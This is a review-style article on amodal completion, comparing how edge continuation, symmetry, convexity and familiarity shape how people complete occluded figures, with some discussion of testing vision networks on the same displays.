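# Local and global cues in how people and vision models complete occluded objects

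## What completing an occluded object means

Amodal completion is the perception of a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever hides it. In *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception* (2018), Nanay gives the example of a cat behind a picket fence. Only strips of the cat are visible, but the viewer sees one whole animal. Almost every ordinary scene contains occlusion (one object covering part of another). Thielen, Bosch and colleagues report in *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* (2019) that infants of about four months already complete occluded objects.

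The visible image offers two kinds of evidence about the hidden part of an object: the edges that run up to the occluder (the object in front) and the regularity of the shape as a whole. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much each contributes. Researchers now test artificial neural networks that recognise or reconstruct images on the same sort of pictures, partly to find out whether the networks use whole shapes or rely on smaller pieces of evidence.

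### Amodal and modal completion

Gerbino (2020), in *Amodal Completion Revisited*, traces the word "amodal" to a 1951 conference paper by the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte and his colleague Burke. They used "amodal data" to mean parts of the perceived world that people take as real although they see no colour there. Colour is specific to vision, so a part perceived without colour lacks the visual mode. In 1954 the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa began writing about amodal *completion*, using the phrase for a process as well as an experience.

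In modal completion, a viewer sees a contour or surface in front that the image does not contain. The standard example is Kanizsa's triangle, which consists of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, and three black arrowheads, all on plain white. Through modal completion, most people see a bright white triangle lying on top, with crisp edges that continue across blank paper. They also see the arrowheads as the corners of a second triangle that passes behind the white one, and the cut discs as whole discs that the white triangle partly covers. These are both amodal completions.

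According to Scherzer and Faul (2019), in *From Michotte Until Today*, researchers currently use two tests to classify completions: whether the added region has sensory qualities such as brightness and colour, and whether it is in plain view. If the region meets both tests, the completion is modal; otherwise it is amodal. Scherzer and Faul think this division is too crude. They point out that the outline of a hidden part can be as evident to the viewer as the colour of a visible surface, so it is strange to count colour as visual but not shape. The two tests agree for flat shapes behind a rectangle, and the labels cause little trouble there.

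### A cross with one arm hidden

A grey rectangle lies over a black cross with four equal arms, covering the whole right arm and a little of the centre and leaving the other three arms visible. The right edge of the upright bar runs down from the top, stops at the rectangle, then reappears below it and continues to the foot. Where the edge stops, it forms a T-junction with the rectangle. The rectangle's border runs straight on, like the top of a T, and the edge of the cross ends against it, like the stem.

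Local completion fills in the hidden part of a shape by continuing the visible edges from where they meet the occluder. If a grey rectangle hides the right arm of a cross, local completion draws a straight line from the upper junction to the lower one, leaving an upright bar with a single arm on the left, roughly a T lying on its side. Global completion makes the whole shape symmetric or otherwise regular, so it restores the fourth arm. The mosaic interpretation adds no hidden part and treats the visible fragment as the entire shape, with three arms and a notch that the grey rectangle fits into.

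All three answers fit the picture exactly, as do countless others that nobody would think of, such as a hidden arm with a ragged end. Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman (2016) showed human observers a cross of this kind in *Differentiating Global and Local Contour Completion Using a Dot Localization Paradigm*. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a vision model on a schematic version in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*. In *Amodal Completion of a Target Template Enhances Attentional Guidance in Visual Search*, Chen, Schnabl and colleagues (2018) used a cross beside a square as the target in a search task. Under some conditions, their participants found the occluded cross no more efficiently than the bare notched fragment, which suggests that the mosaic interpretation is sometimes available to people too.

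Both local and global completion can be described as the simple answer, which is one reason the argument has lasted. In *Competing Global and Local Completions in Visual Occlusion*, van Lier, van der Helm and Leeuwenberg (1995) explain that a global completion makes the completed shape as simple as possible, while a local completion makes the added piece as simple as possible. A straight line is a simpler addition than an arm with three sides and two corners, but it leaves a lopsided cross, which is a less simple figure than a full one. They warn that exactly which shape counts as the global or local completion depends on how simplicity is measured.

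In many displays, local and global completion predict the same hidden shape. If a square covers part of a disc, continuing the curved edge gives a disc, and so does making the whole shape regular. A person or network that completes the disc therefore shows only that some completion took place. Van Lier's group calls patterns like the disc convergent and patterns like the cross divergent. Divergent patterns are conflict displays, in which local and global completion predict different shapes, so a viewer's answer helps show which kind of evidence they relied on. How people complete conflict displays varies with the figure and the task.

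### What people see and what they know

The best-known evidence that completion is more than guessing from knowledge of familiar objects is Michotte's triangle, which Michotte published with Thinès and Crabbé in 1964. The drawing looks like the outline of a tall triangle, except that the lines cross over each other in the middle. When a pencil covers the middle, the viewer sees a plain triangle whose sides run straight behind the pencil. Removing the pencil reveals the crossing lines, but when it is put back, the viewer sees the plain triangle again, despite now knowing about the crossing.

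So the percept can contradict a fresh and certain memory. But Thielen and colleagues list experiments in which familiarity with an object, or the objects shown around it or just before it, did affect completion, probably at a later stage. In Michotte's drawing, the visible lines point straight at each other across the gap, which is about as strong as edge evidence gets. The demonstration shows only that edges this strong can override knowledge.

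Gerbino uses the triangle to argue against the common definition of amodal completion as the perception of an object's hidden parts. The parts hidden behind Michotte's pencil are crossing lines, and nobody perceives them. An ability to perceive them, Gerbino writes, "should be called extrasensory, not amodal, perception". On his account, the visible pieces evoke a model of an object, and completion extends those pieces to fit the model. A person who sees a complete disc behind a square would see the same thing if the hidden part of the disc had a piece missing, so when the disc really is complete, the match is a coincidence.

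This matters for reading work on machines, because computer vision uses the same term for a different goal. *PHAC* (2026), for example, restores the hidden parts of people in pictures and measures how much its estimate of the hidden region overlaps the true one. That standard is sensible for an image editor, but by it a person looking at Michotte's triangle is wrong, even though their perception is a textbook case of amodal completion. Testing whether a model completes objects *as people do* requires comparing its answer with what people perceive, rather than with the true contents of the hidden region.

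### Completing a shape or recognising it from its parts

Viewers can also cope with occlusion by identifying an object from its visible parts without representing its hidden contour, which Carrigan and colleagues call recognition from partial information. For example, a viewer who sees a cat's tail sticking out from behind a box concludes that there is a cat. Carrigan and colleagues discuss a drawing in which a cat's head and tail emerge from behind an occluder, along with a vase and a curved line. People readily report a cat, even though the edges that line up across the occluder join the cat's head to the vase and its tail to the curved line. Their extreme case is a kitchen cabinet with opaque doors, whose owner can say what is inside without seeing it.

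Carrigan's team propose that completion involves two separate processes. Edge continuation is automatic and gives the hidden boundary a precise position. Recognition from partial information lets people judge what the object likely is, or whether it is likely symmetrical, but leaves the boundary vague. On this view, the fourth arm of the cross is a case of recognition, like the cat and the cabinet, so people may judge that it is there but don't perceive its outline the way they perceive the sides of Michotte's triangle.

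Peta, Fantoni and Gerbino (2019), in *Mid-level Priming by Completion vs. Mosaic Solutions*, object that this proposal lumps symmetry together with familiarity. Any viewer can pick up a figure's symmetry from its visible contours, whereas familiarity depends on what a particular viewer has seen before. They also cite a 1981 demonstration by the psychologist Albert Bregman, in which scattered fragments of letters were hard to read until he added the shape that covers the missing pieces. That shape contains no part of any letter, so Peta and colleagues argue that it should not help if recognition needed only the visible parts. The argument is good but not quite decisive, because an occluder also shows which borders of the fragments are real and which are only where the cover begins. That alone could help a reader who filled in nothing. Given this dispute, it is safest to use "global completion"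 for the resulting shape, whichever process produced it.

A classification test does not even show what shape the machine completed. If a machine labels the occluded cross "cross", it may have restored the fourth arm, or it may have detected only three arms meeting at right angles, which was enough to rule out every other label on its list. Errors are just as hard to interpret. A machine that continued the edges flawlessly would end up with a T on its side, answer accordingly, and be marked wrong.

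In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) similarly observe that networks had reached human-level performance at labelling objects, but their internal workings remained tied to the input and contained nothing that could properly be called an object. They describe a better test, which psychologists had already used on people. It relies on priming, in which seeing one picture speeds up the response to a similar picture shortly afterwards. If people complete an occluded object, it should prime them as the whole shape does, and differently from the visible fragment alone. Experiments supported this prediction. Networks do not have reaction times of that sort, but researchers can still test whether the occluded cross affects a network more like a full cross, a T on its side or a notched fragment.

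### The networks that face these displays

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "teapot". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple numerical units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units until the right category tends to get the highest score.

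A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters at every position in an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain tilt. Later layers combine the results over increasingly wide areas, so the two ends of the broken edge in the cross can influence the same unit only in a layer whose units cover an area wide enough to include both.

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts an image into square patches. Components called attention heads then let every patch draw information from every other patch, however distant, from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that such a network needs no convolutions. After training on large amounts of data, it performed very well compared with the best convolutional neural networks (CNNs) of the time and took much less computing power to train.

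A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a vision transformer trained, without category labels, to fill in patches withheld from each picture. Its encoder processes the remaining patches, and its decoder predicts the pixels of the missing ones. An MAE is useful for testing the cross because its output is an image that anyone can inspect for a fourth arm. The parallel with human vision has limits. In the display that Li and colleagues used, the encoder receives nothing from the masked region, so there is no grey rectangle for the model to treat as an object in front. The decoder also fills the gap with visible pixels, whereas people see no colour in the hidden part of an amodally completed object, so one can fairly compare only the shape.

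An internal representation is the pattern of activity that an image produces in a layer of a network. If two images produce nearly the same pattern, the network treats them as alike at that layer, even if its final labels for them differ. By comparing these patterns, researchers can look for a completed shape inside a classifier that outputs only a label.

An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, such as black silhouettes for a network trained on colour photographs. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe convolutional classifiers as somewhat brittle when applied to a new domain. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) describes partial occlusion as a known weakness even for networks that matched people on standard benchmarks. The cross behind its rectangle is partly hidden, and the picture is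 a flat diagram unlike most of what a network trained on photographs has seen, so such a network could give a wrong answer because of either the occlusion or the unfamiliar kind of image.

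## How people continue edges behind an occluder

In the cross with one hidden arm, local completion joins the two visible stretches of the upright bar's right edge with a straight line. Much of the research on how people make such joins starts from a theory that the psychologists Philip Kellman and Thomas Shipley published in 1991. On their account, the visual system finds where edges are interrupted, registers each edge's direction at that point, determines which pairs of edges can be joined, and fills in a contour between them. None of these steps depends on symmetry, familiar objects or the figure's overall shape.

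### Where an edge stops

The process begins at junctions such as the two T-junctions where the cross meets the rectangle. Van Lier (1999) cites the psychologist Irvin Rock's explanation of why a T-junction suggests occlusion. If the cross really had a notch, its edges would have to end exactly at the rectangle's border, and the visual system avoids interpretations that depend on such a coincidence.

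Kellman and Shipley use a broader term, tangent discontinuity, for any point where a contour has no single orientation, such as the corner of a square or the point where the stem of a T meets the bar. Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer (2010), in *3D and Spatiotemporal Interpolation in Object and Surface Formation*, note that occlusion can be proved to always produce such points in the image. Completed contours generally begin and end at these points, and rounding off the corners of the notched discs in a figure like Kanizsa's triangle weakens the illusory edges. But a discontinuity alone is not enough for completion, because many corners in a picture are just the corners of objects.

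Cells in the first visual areas of the cortex respond to edges of a particular tilt at a particular place (Kellman, 2003, *Interpolation processes in the visual perception of objects*). End-stopped cells respond when a contour ends within the small area they cover, and some researchers have proposed that these cells detect the junctions.

It also matters which surface a border belongs to. In *Object Interpolation in Three Dimensions*, Kellman, Garrigan and Shipley (2005) discuss a 1989 experiment by Nakayama, Shimojo and Silverman. The experimenters showed people faces interrupted by strips and used stereoscopic depth to move the strips forwards or backwards. People recognised the faces better when the strips appeared nearer than the face. The experimenters proposed that the borders then belonged to the strips, so the pieces of face could join up behind them.

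### Which edges can be joined

Two edges are relatable if a smooth curve can join them while bending only one way and turning through no more than 90 degrees. The curve must also match the direction of each edge at the point where it meets that edge.

To state this as a formula, take two edges, E1 and E2, that both stop at an occluder. At the end of each edge, draw a line at right angles to it, and extend the two lines until they cross. R is the length of the longer line, from the end of its edge to the crossing, and r is the length of the shorter one. The angle between the two lines is φ, which is also the angle through which a joining curve must turn. According to Shipley and Kellman (1992), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects and Illusory Figures*, the edges are relatable if

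0 ≤ R cos φ ≤ r

The cosine of φ is negative above 90 degrees, so the left-hand part of the condition excludes turns of more than 90 degrees. The right-hand part excludes edges that are too far out of line for the angle between them. In other words, the two edges would have to meet if both continued in a straight line from where they disappear.

Suppose one edge runs horizontally from the left and disappears behind an occluder. A second edge emerges 4 centimetres to the right of that point and 2 centimetres above it, and rises to the right at 30 degrees. R is about 8.93 centimetres, r is 8 and φ is 30 degrees. R cos φ is about 7.73, which is between 0 and 8, so the edges are relatable. If the second edge continued straight back behind the occluder, it would meet the line of the first edge about half a centimetre past where the first edge disappears.

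If the second edge emerges 3 centimetres higher instead of 2, at the same angle, R grows to 9.93 while r stays at 8. R cos φ is then 8.60, which is more than r, so the pair fails. The backward continuation of the second edge now runs into the visible part of the first. A straight line between the two ends would climb at about 37 degrees, so a curve that starts out horizontal has to become steeper than that and then flatten to 30 degrees. It would have to bend both ways, so no suitable curve exists.

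Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer also give an equivalent version of the rule that is quicker to apply. If the first edge ends at the origin, heading right along the horizontal axis, and the second begins at the point (x, y), then the second edge's angle must lie between arctan(y/x) and 90 degrees. For the two pairs above, the lower limits are 26.6 and 36.9 degrees, so an angle of 30 degrees satisfies the rule only for the first pair. If the second edge is parallel to the first, its angle is 0, so y must also be 0 and the two edges must lie exactly in line, as the two stretches of the cross's upright bar do.

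The formula determines whether two edges can be joined but not the exact path of the hidden contour, which researchers still dispute. One candidate, which always exists for relatable edges, consists of one circular arc and one straight segment. For the pair that passed, it would be an arc with a radius of 2 centimetres followed by about 3.5 centimetres of straight line. Any other smooth curve between the same two edges bends more sharply somewhere.

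### How strongly edges join

Shipley and Kellman tested the rule on 20 students, who saw four corners of a four-sided figure sticking out from behind an occluder. The students rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the visible parts looked like pieces of one figure. The experimenters varied the height and tilt of the right-hand edges and their distance from the left-hand ones. With all the edges parallel, the average rating was 8.9 when they were in line and 3.0 when the right-hand edges were moved up by a third of a degree of visual angle (the angle that something takes up at the eye). With the right-hand edges tilted by about 25 degrees, the same upward shift raised the rating from 3.8 to 4.7. Relatability predicts this reversal, because a tilted edge can join smoothly only if it is also displaced. A simple preference for well-aligned edges would not produce it.

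The students also rated a matching set of illusory figures. Across both sets, relatable edges averaged 5.4 and non-relatable ones 2.4, with some overlap. The rule therefore sorts edges fairly well, but ratings still vary a lot among the pairs that satisfy it.

Some of that variation comes from the turning angle. Kellman reports that joining is strongest for edges in a straight line and weakens steadily as the angle between them grows, to almost nothing at about 90 degrees. People also tolerate slightly more misalignment than the formula allows. In another of Shipley and Kellman's experiments, with only parallel edges, the impression of unity faded out when the edges were misaligned by around a quarter of a degree of visual angle, or 6.5 millimetres on a screen 150 centimetres away.

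The size of the gap matters in proportion to the length of edge on view. The support ratio is the visible length of an edge divided by its total length, including the hidden part:

(L1 + L2) / (L1 + L2 + g)

L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two visible stretches, and g is the gap between them. If the cross's upright bar shows 3 centimetres of edge above the rectangle and 3 below, with a gap of 2, the support ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. A taller rectangle that left 1 centimetre showing at each end would lower the ratio to 0.25. Kellman writes that the strength of joining is roughly proportional to this ratio over a wide range of image sizes. Moving closer to the picture enlarges its image but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the join should look about as strong at any distance.

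### What the rule leaves out

Van Lier cites a 1992 critique by Boselie and Wouterlood with examples where relatability fails to predict the shape people see. Tse (1999), in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion*, argues that relatability is not necessary for completion, because people also see fragments as one object when their edges are not relatable.

Kellman, Garrigan and Shipley accept that relatability does not predict the completions in Tse's displays, but they attribute these completions to a second process that spreads surface colour and texture behind the occluder. For example, if several round holes in a surface show the same blue, people tend to see one blue thing behind the surface, although a round hole has no corner from which an edge could continue. This explanation preserves relatability as a theory of contours, but it implies that people can see two fragments as one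 object even when no contour joins them.

It also makes the theory harder to test. Fulvio, Singh and Maloney (2009) point out that testing relatability requires an explicit criterion for when completion has occurred. Ratings of how unified fragments look are a weak criterion, since matching colour can raise them even when the edges contribute nothing. Dot localisation, in which people judge where a dot lies relative to the hidden boundary, measures the perceived contour more directly.

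### Paths in clutter and edges in nature

A different kind of experiment measures how well people link separate edges without an occluder. In 1993 David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess filled displays with small striped patches, most tilted at random. In some displays, a few patches lay along an invisible path, each tilted to follow it. Observers saw two displays and had to pick the one with the path.

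*Contour integration* (Hess, May and Dumoulin, 2013) reviews experiments in which people looked for a path made of separate patches. They found straight and gently curved paths easily, but their performance dropped abruptly when the path became very curved. The path also became much harder to find when the experimenters turned every patch on it by 90 degrees, so that the patches lay across it like the rungs of a ladder. An ideal observer, which makes perfect use of the image, would do equally well whether the patches lay along the path or across it, so the difference must come from the way human vision links edges.

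Field and his colleagues found that people could detect a path almost as well when light and dark were swapped in every other patch. This suggests that people don't rely on single brain cells that each cover a long, thin strip of the image. Such a cell adds up the light along its strip, so the swap should have stopped it from detecting a straight path. The researchers proposed instead that cells form an "association field", in which each cell strengthens the response of others whose preferred edges would continue its own along a smooth curve. The anatomy of the visual cortex fits this idea, since long-range connections tend to link cells whose preferred edges have the same tilt and lie along the same line.

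Linking is rather slow, especially around bends. When the patches kept changing their tilt, people could link a straight path at up to about 10 cycles per second, but a strongly curved path only at up to 1 or 2.

The path experiments match relatability less closely than they can seem to. Kellman, Garrigan and Shipley cite the 1993 experiments as evidence that linking declines to a limit at around 90 degrees, but observers stopped finding paths reliably once neighbouring patches differed by more than about 30 degrees. Picking a path out of clutter may be harder than joining two long edges at an occluder. The two tasks may also use different stages of vision. *Path Integration Reflects an Intermediate Representation in Contour Perception* notes that people do not see a continuous contour running through striped patches, even when they detect the path. If the centre of each patch matches the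 background, clear illusory contours appear between the patches. The path experiments are therefore good evidence that people link edges along smooth curves, but they reveal little about the boundary that people go on to see.

To find out why vision links edges in this way, Geisler, Perry, Super and Gallogly measured in 2001 how often edges at various relative positions and angles occur together in images of natural scenes. Hess and colleagues report that such studies show pairs of edges tend to lie along a common line or the arc of a common circle. Two edges on the same circle are the case where R equals r in the relatability formula. Kellman, Garrigan and Palmer report that in Geisler's data, two edge segments from the same contour met the relatability condition far more often than not.

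That makes it likely that the rule helps people see objects correctly, but its accuracy also depends on how often edges of different objects happen to be relatable. If this were common, joining every relatable pair would produce many false objects. In such cases, people can also use other evidence, including depth and surface colour.

### One process or two

The contours in Kanizsa's triangle also start at corners and follow the direction of visible edges. Kellman and Shipley therefore proposed the identity hypothesis, that one process produces both amodal and modal completions. On this view, the visible edges determine how the completed edge connects them, and the depth of the surrounding surfaces determines whether it appears behind something or in front. At a T-junction, the occluder's border continues straight, so the completed edge has to pass behind it. At the corner of a notched disc,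 neither edge continues, and the completed edge can appear in front.

Shipley and Kellman's ratings were their first main evidence. For each occluded figure, they made an illusory figure with the same visible edges, and students rated the clarity of its illusory contours. The average clarity ratings correlated with the unity ratings at 0.98 in the experiment with parallel edges and at 0.96 in the one with tilted edges. In the parallel-edge experiment, the correlation was already 0.95 over the first five trials, before students had much chance to notice that alignment was changing and rate that instead of what they saw. The ratings show convincingly that the same arrangements of edges strengthen both kinds of completion, but they can't show that the completed contours have the same shape.

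In *A Common Mechanism for Illusory and Occluded Object Completion* (1998), Kellman, Yin and Shipley used figures in which an occluded contour and an illusory contour join to make a single edge. People classified these hybrid figures faster and more accurately than control displays, and the advantage was the same as for ordinary occluded and illusory figures.

Kellman adds an argument from Petter's effect. When two overlapping shapes are the same uniform black, people still see two shapes, one in front of the other. The shape whose missing edges cross the smaller gap usually appears in front, with illusory contours, and the other appears to pass behind it. To order the shapes this way, the visual system must compare the lengths of the missing edges, so it must locate those edges before giving them a modal or amodal appearance.

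Anderson, Singh and Fleming (2002) challenged the hypothesis in *The Interpolation of Object and Surface Structure*. In 2003, Kellman wrote that the process represents the boundary's location in essentially the same way in modal and amodal completion. Singh (2004), in *Modal and amodal completion generate different shapes*, measured perceived shape directly and found evidence against the hypothesis. He asked people to adjust a comparison figure until it matched the contour they perceived, using displays of overlapping objects and displays adapted from Kanizsa's figures. He found large, systematic differences in both, with amodal contours looking more angular, closer to a sharp corner, than the corresponding modal ones.

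Kellman, Garrigan and Shipley restated the hypothesis in 2005, citing the earlier experiments and arguments, and Kellman, Garrigan and colleagues (2007) defended it again in an exchange with Anderson. Their theory might accommodate Singh's result. In 2003 Kellman described an early stage that makes more connections than people end up seeing, followed by later stages that delete some of them and determine what is in front. If the later stages can also reshape a contour, a shared early stage could still lead to different final shapes. Petter's effect supports a shared early stage, but Singh's measurements are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that the finished contours are the same. Evidence that a person or a network sees Kanizsa's triangle therefore doesn't reliably predict the exact shape they would give an object behind an occluder.

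## How people use symmetry and regularity

Joining the visible edges of the cross can only produce a T on its side. Yet people often complete figures like it symmetrically, and one explanation is that they see whichever whole shape is simplest. Gestalt psychologists in the early twentieth century held that perception tends towards regular, orderly results. In 1953, Hochberg and McAlister tried to make this idea more concrete with the global-minimum principle, the principle that people interpret a figure in the way that takes the least information to define (de Wit and van Lier, 2002).

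Testing the principle requires a way to measure the information in a shape. Structural information theory, which the psychologist Emanuel Leeuwenberg began to develop in 1969, provides one. Researchers write the shape's outline as a string of symbols, shorten the string with fixed rules and count the symbols that remain.

### From an outline to a number

The coder traces the outline and gives every edge and corner a symbol, using the same symbol for edges of equal length and for corners of equal angle. Three rules then shorten the string. Van Lier, van der Helm and Leeuwenberg (1994), in *Integrating global and local aspects of visual occlusion*, set out these rules, which work as follows on short strings of letters:

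| Regularity | String | Code | Information load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | kkkk | 4 × (k) | 1 |
| Symmetry | pqrqp | S[(p)(q), (r)] | 3 |
| Alternation | xyxz | ⟨(x)⟩/⟨(y)(z)⟩ | 3 |

The information load is the number of symbols left in the code, plus one for each group of symbols that the code treats as a unit. The string ababab, for example, becomes 3 × (ab), which has a load of 3 because a, b and the group ab each count once. The rules barely shorten the code for an irregular outline, so its load stays high.

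In their 1995 paper, van Lier and colleagues apply the method to a star with three sharp points. Its outline has six equal edges (k), and the points (b) alternate with shallow notches (a). A rectangle hides one point and the notch on either side of it.

Global completion restores the star. The full outline is written as kbakbkakbka, which shortens to 3 × (S[(k), (b)]a). This shorter code has a load of 4, one each for k, b, a and the group that repeats three times.

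Local completion extends the two interrupted edges until they meet at a new corner, which turns the figure into an arrowhead. If l stands for each lengthened edge and c for the new corner, the outline is lbkakblc. This shortens to S[(l)(b)(k), (a)]c, with a load of 5.

The star has the simpler outline, but most people drew the arrowhead. When each participant saw only one figure, 83% of the drawings that matched either completion were arrowheads.

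### Adding the hidden part and the position

The 1995 measure adds a score for the hidden part. It counts the edges and corners that the completion adds, not counting the continuation of a visible edge. The star adds five elements: the hidden point, the two edges that form it and the two notches, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. The arrowhead adds only one corner, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6, so the measure now predicts the shape that most people drew. For the cross, a straight join adds nothing, while a fourth arm adds three edges and four corners.

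A hidden part can be regular too, so van Lier and colleagues also tried shortening the string of hidden elements before counting them. The star's hidden string, akbka, becomes S[(a)(k), (b)], which lowers its hidden score to 3 and its total to 7. The arrowhead's total stays at 6, which is still lower than the star's, but by a smaller margin.

Their 1994 paper had included another term, for how the shapes lie relative to each other. It gives the example of a driver on a misty road that runs straight to the horizon. Part of what the driver sees could be an obelisk whose sides happen to line up with the road's, but people don't see it that way. With this term, the measure penalises interpretations that depend on such coincidences.

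To calculate the penalty, the coder describes each junction as drawn, then describes it again with the shapes moved slightly apart. The penalty is the number of extra elements in the second description. Two sticks that touch end to end make a hook, which takes three elements to describe: a length, an angle and another length. Once the sticks are apart, the description takes five elements, so seeing the hook as two sticks adds 2. An edge that disappears behind another shape adds nothing, because a small shift leaves the same kind of junction.

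In one figure that van Lier and colleagues analyze, one interpretation has simpler shapes than its rival, with a load of 10 rather than 13. But it requires coincidences at four junctions, which add 8, while the rival requires none. The hidden part adds 1 to each, for totals of 19 and 14. Most people preferred the interpretation with the lower total, and nobody preferred the other. The penalty for coincidences also counts against the mosaic interpretation of the cross.

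The three-part measure correctly predicted the preferred interpretation for 95% of 144 patterns. On their own, the shape, position and hidden-part scores correctly predicted 52%, 65% and 49%. This is good evidence that no single kind of simplicity is enough, but weaker evidence that the measure can predict preferences for new figures, because other researchers had already published these patterns and people's responses to them, partly as counterexamples to earlier versions of the theory.

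### How preferences change with the occluder

For the 1995 experiments, van Lier and colleagues made 12 new patterns from six symmetrical shapes. Each shape appeared in two patterns, with a rectangle hiding more of it in one than in the other, so the two patterns had the same symmetrical completion but different local completions. The experimenters ruled out the mosaic interpretation by telling participants that each picture showed a shape behind a rectangle and asking them to draw the hidden contour.

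When 21 students drew all 12 patterns, 81% of their completions were global and 13% were local if little was hidden. If more was hidden, 28% were global and 64% were local. In a second version, 288 students each drew one pattern, shown at one of 24 orientations, and the global share fell from 69% to 15% when more was hidden. How much people use symmetry therefore depends heavily on where the occluder lies.

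The global completion had the simpler outline in all 12 patterns, so outline simplicity alone wrongly predicts that people always choose the global completion. In the second experiment, adding the plain count of hidden elements gave correct predictions for 10 patterns, and adding the shortened count gave correct predictions for 11. For the remaining pattern, people were almost evenly divided and the two scores differed by only 1.

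Drawings may reflect what people decide rather than what they see, so the researchers also ran a timed task. 31 students saw a figure behind or in front of a rectangle and judged as quickly as possible whether the figure could match a comparison shape below it. Correct matches took about 1.34 seconds when the figure was partly hidden and 1.04 seconds when it was fully visible. In a pilot with figures whose local and global completions agree, occlusion made no reliable difference.

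Occlusion delayed matching less for whichever completion people tended to draw. When little was hidden, it slowed matches to the global shape by 188 milliseconds and matches to the local shape by 465. When more was hidden, the delays were 328 milliseconds for the global shape and 212 for the local shape. The researchers interpret this as competition, in which each completion weakens as the other strengthens. The global shapes were the same in both sets, so the longer delay for them in the second set fits that explanation. However, the occluder also covered more of them in that set, which could slow matching even without competition. Priming experiments also give evidence of global completion, and *Local and Global Processes in Visual Completion* concludes from them that global processes dominate.

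### Shapes that are only roughly regular

Few natural objects have edges of exactly equal length. If every edge and corner of an outline differs slightly, each gets its own symbol, and the ordinary coding rules cannot shorten the description. Van Lier (1999), in *Investigating global effects in visual occlusion*, proposes replacing exact measurements with broad categories, such as short and long edges, or corners that point outwards and inwards. An uneven zigzag outline then has a simple code, in which edges alternate with outward and inward corners. This code describes a family of possible completions rather than a single one.

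Van Lier asked 15 students to draw the hidden parts of six roughly regular shapes. The visible edges were relatable, so edge continuation predicted a smooth curve. Only 6% of the drawings had a smooth curve, while 77% fitted the categories (53% to 94% across the shapes). The edges and angles the students drew varied in size, as the visible ones did.

This is a looser test than the 1995 experiments, because any drawing that continued the zigzag roughly correctly counted as a success. But it shows that people can extend a pattern they have never seen repeated exactly, and that smooth joining poorly predicts what they draw when the visible outline is jagged.

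Van Lier also considers solid objects, whose fronts hide their backs. In his experiments with Johan Wagemans, people saw a cube with one indentation at the front and another at the back, but the height of the rear indentation was hidden. The front indentation ran either the full height of the cube or only a third of it, and the visible edges near the rear indentation were the same in both cases. People preferred different completions in the two cases, and those edges cannot explain the difference.

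Van Lier also considers the back of a tree trunk. People expect bark, bumps and a roughly round shape there, but no particular bump in a particular place. In his view, perception itself limits what the hidden part could be, and any choice of one exact shape comes later. Carrigan and colleagues similarly propose that judgements based on symmetry leave the boundary vague, but they think a more cognitive process is responsible.

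### A preference for convex shapes

A convex shape, such as an oval, has no dents, while an hourglass is concave at the waist. The same curve can bound either kind of shape, depending on which side the object is on, so a rule about how smoothly two edges join gives the same result for both.

*Convex Grouping Impedes Detection of Stereoscopic Depth* (Liu, 1997) measured the effect of convexity without asking people what shapes they saw. A horizontal bar covered the middle of two pairs of flat regions. If joined behind the bar, one pair would make an oval and the other an hourglass. The two regions in one of the pairs lay at slightly different depths, and people had to say which pair. Liu reasoned that the more strongly people group two regions into one object, the harder it should be to notice that the regions differ in depth.

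People were right 73% of the time with the oval pair and 86% with the hourglass pair. The difference remained when the oval's hidden contours would have been less smooth than the hourglass's. It disappeared when the bar lay behind the regions, where it could not hide a connection between them. The task has a correct answer, and grouping makes people worse at it, so the result is hard to attribute to participants guessing what the experimenter wanted.

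Liu, Jacobs and Basri (1999) conclude in *The role of convexity in perceptual completion* that convexity sometimes outweighs good continuation, the Gestalt principle that people join edges smoothly. *Perceptual Completion Behind Occluders* reports further evidence that people group regions more strongly when convex contours would join them than when concave contours of the same shape would.

Convexity can be hard to isolate. In *Rapid figure-ground responses to stereograms reveal an advantage for a convex foreground*, a study of which regions people see as being in front, Bertamini and Lawson (2008) note that researchers have to separate convexity from size and regularity, and that complex convex and concave shapes cannot be matched for both area and length of outline. An oval is more compact than an hourglass, so people may partly be responding to compactness in Liu's displays. Whether they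 respond to convexity or compactness, the result depends on the shape of the whole region and not just on its edges.

A preference for convexity can favour the less symmetrical completion. A full cross has four inward corners and the T on its side has two, so this preference would support the T, the local completion. Peta and colleagues likewise concluded from a priming experiment that convexity and the ease of joining edges can both compete with symmetry.

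### Familiar shapes and shapes just seen

Regular shapes are often familiar too, so it is hard to separate the effects of regularity and familiarity. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that familiarity alone can determine how people complete a shape, because people strongly prefer some completions that produce unfamiliar shapes. Kanizsa's drawing of two horses behind an occluder also supports this doubt, because people see a single, impossibly long horse.

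Recent exposure has clearer effects. *Electrophysiological evidence of the amodal representation of symmetry in extrastriate areas* (Rampone, Adam and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies in which seeing a whole shape changed how people completed it behind an occluder soon afterwards. In one of these studies, the effect was especially strong when the visible part allowed several completions.

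Their own experiments used scalp electrodes to record a brain response that symmetrical shapes reliably produce, starting about a quarter of a second after the shape appears. Participants saw a whole abstract shape for 250 milliseconds. A rectangle then covered it for 250 milliseconds before moving aside to uncover one half of either the same shape or a new one. With symmetrical shapes, the response returned when the half belonged to the shape people had just seen, but not when it belonged to a new one. A second experiment gave the same result when the half-shape appeared above or below the original position, so a lingering trace at one place on the retina cannot explain it.

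The symmetry here seems to have come from memory. Half of a mirror-symmetrical polygon has no symmetry of its own, so it gives the viewer little reason to expect any. But the three visible arms of the cross already repeat a pattern, so people might complete it symmetrically without first seeing the whole figure.

One of van Lier's 1995 patterns may also show an effect of context. When students drew it along with the 11 others, 95% of the drawings that matched either the local or the global completion were global, compared with 29% when each student drew only one pattern. Seeing several regular shapes in a row may have encouraged the first group to look for regularity, although the second version also varied the orientation.

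### Whether simplicity depends on the code

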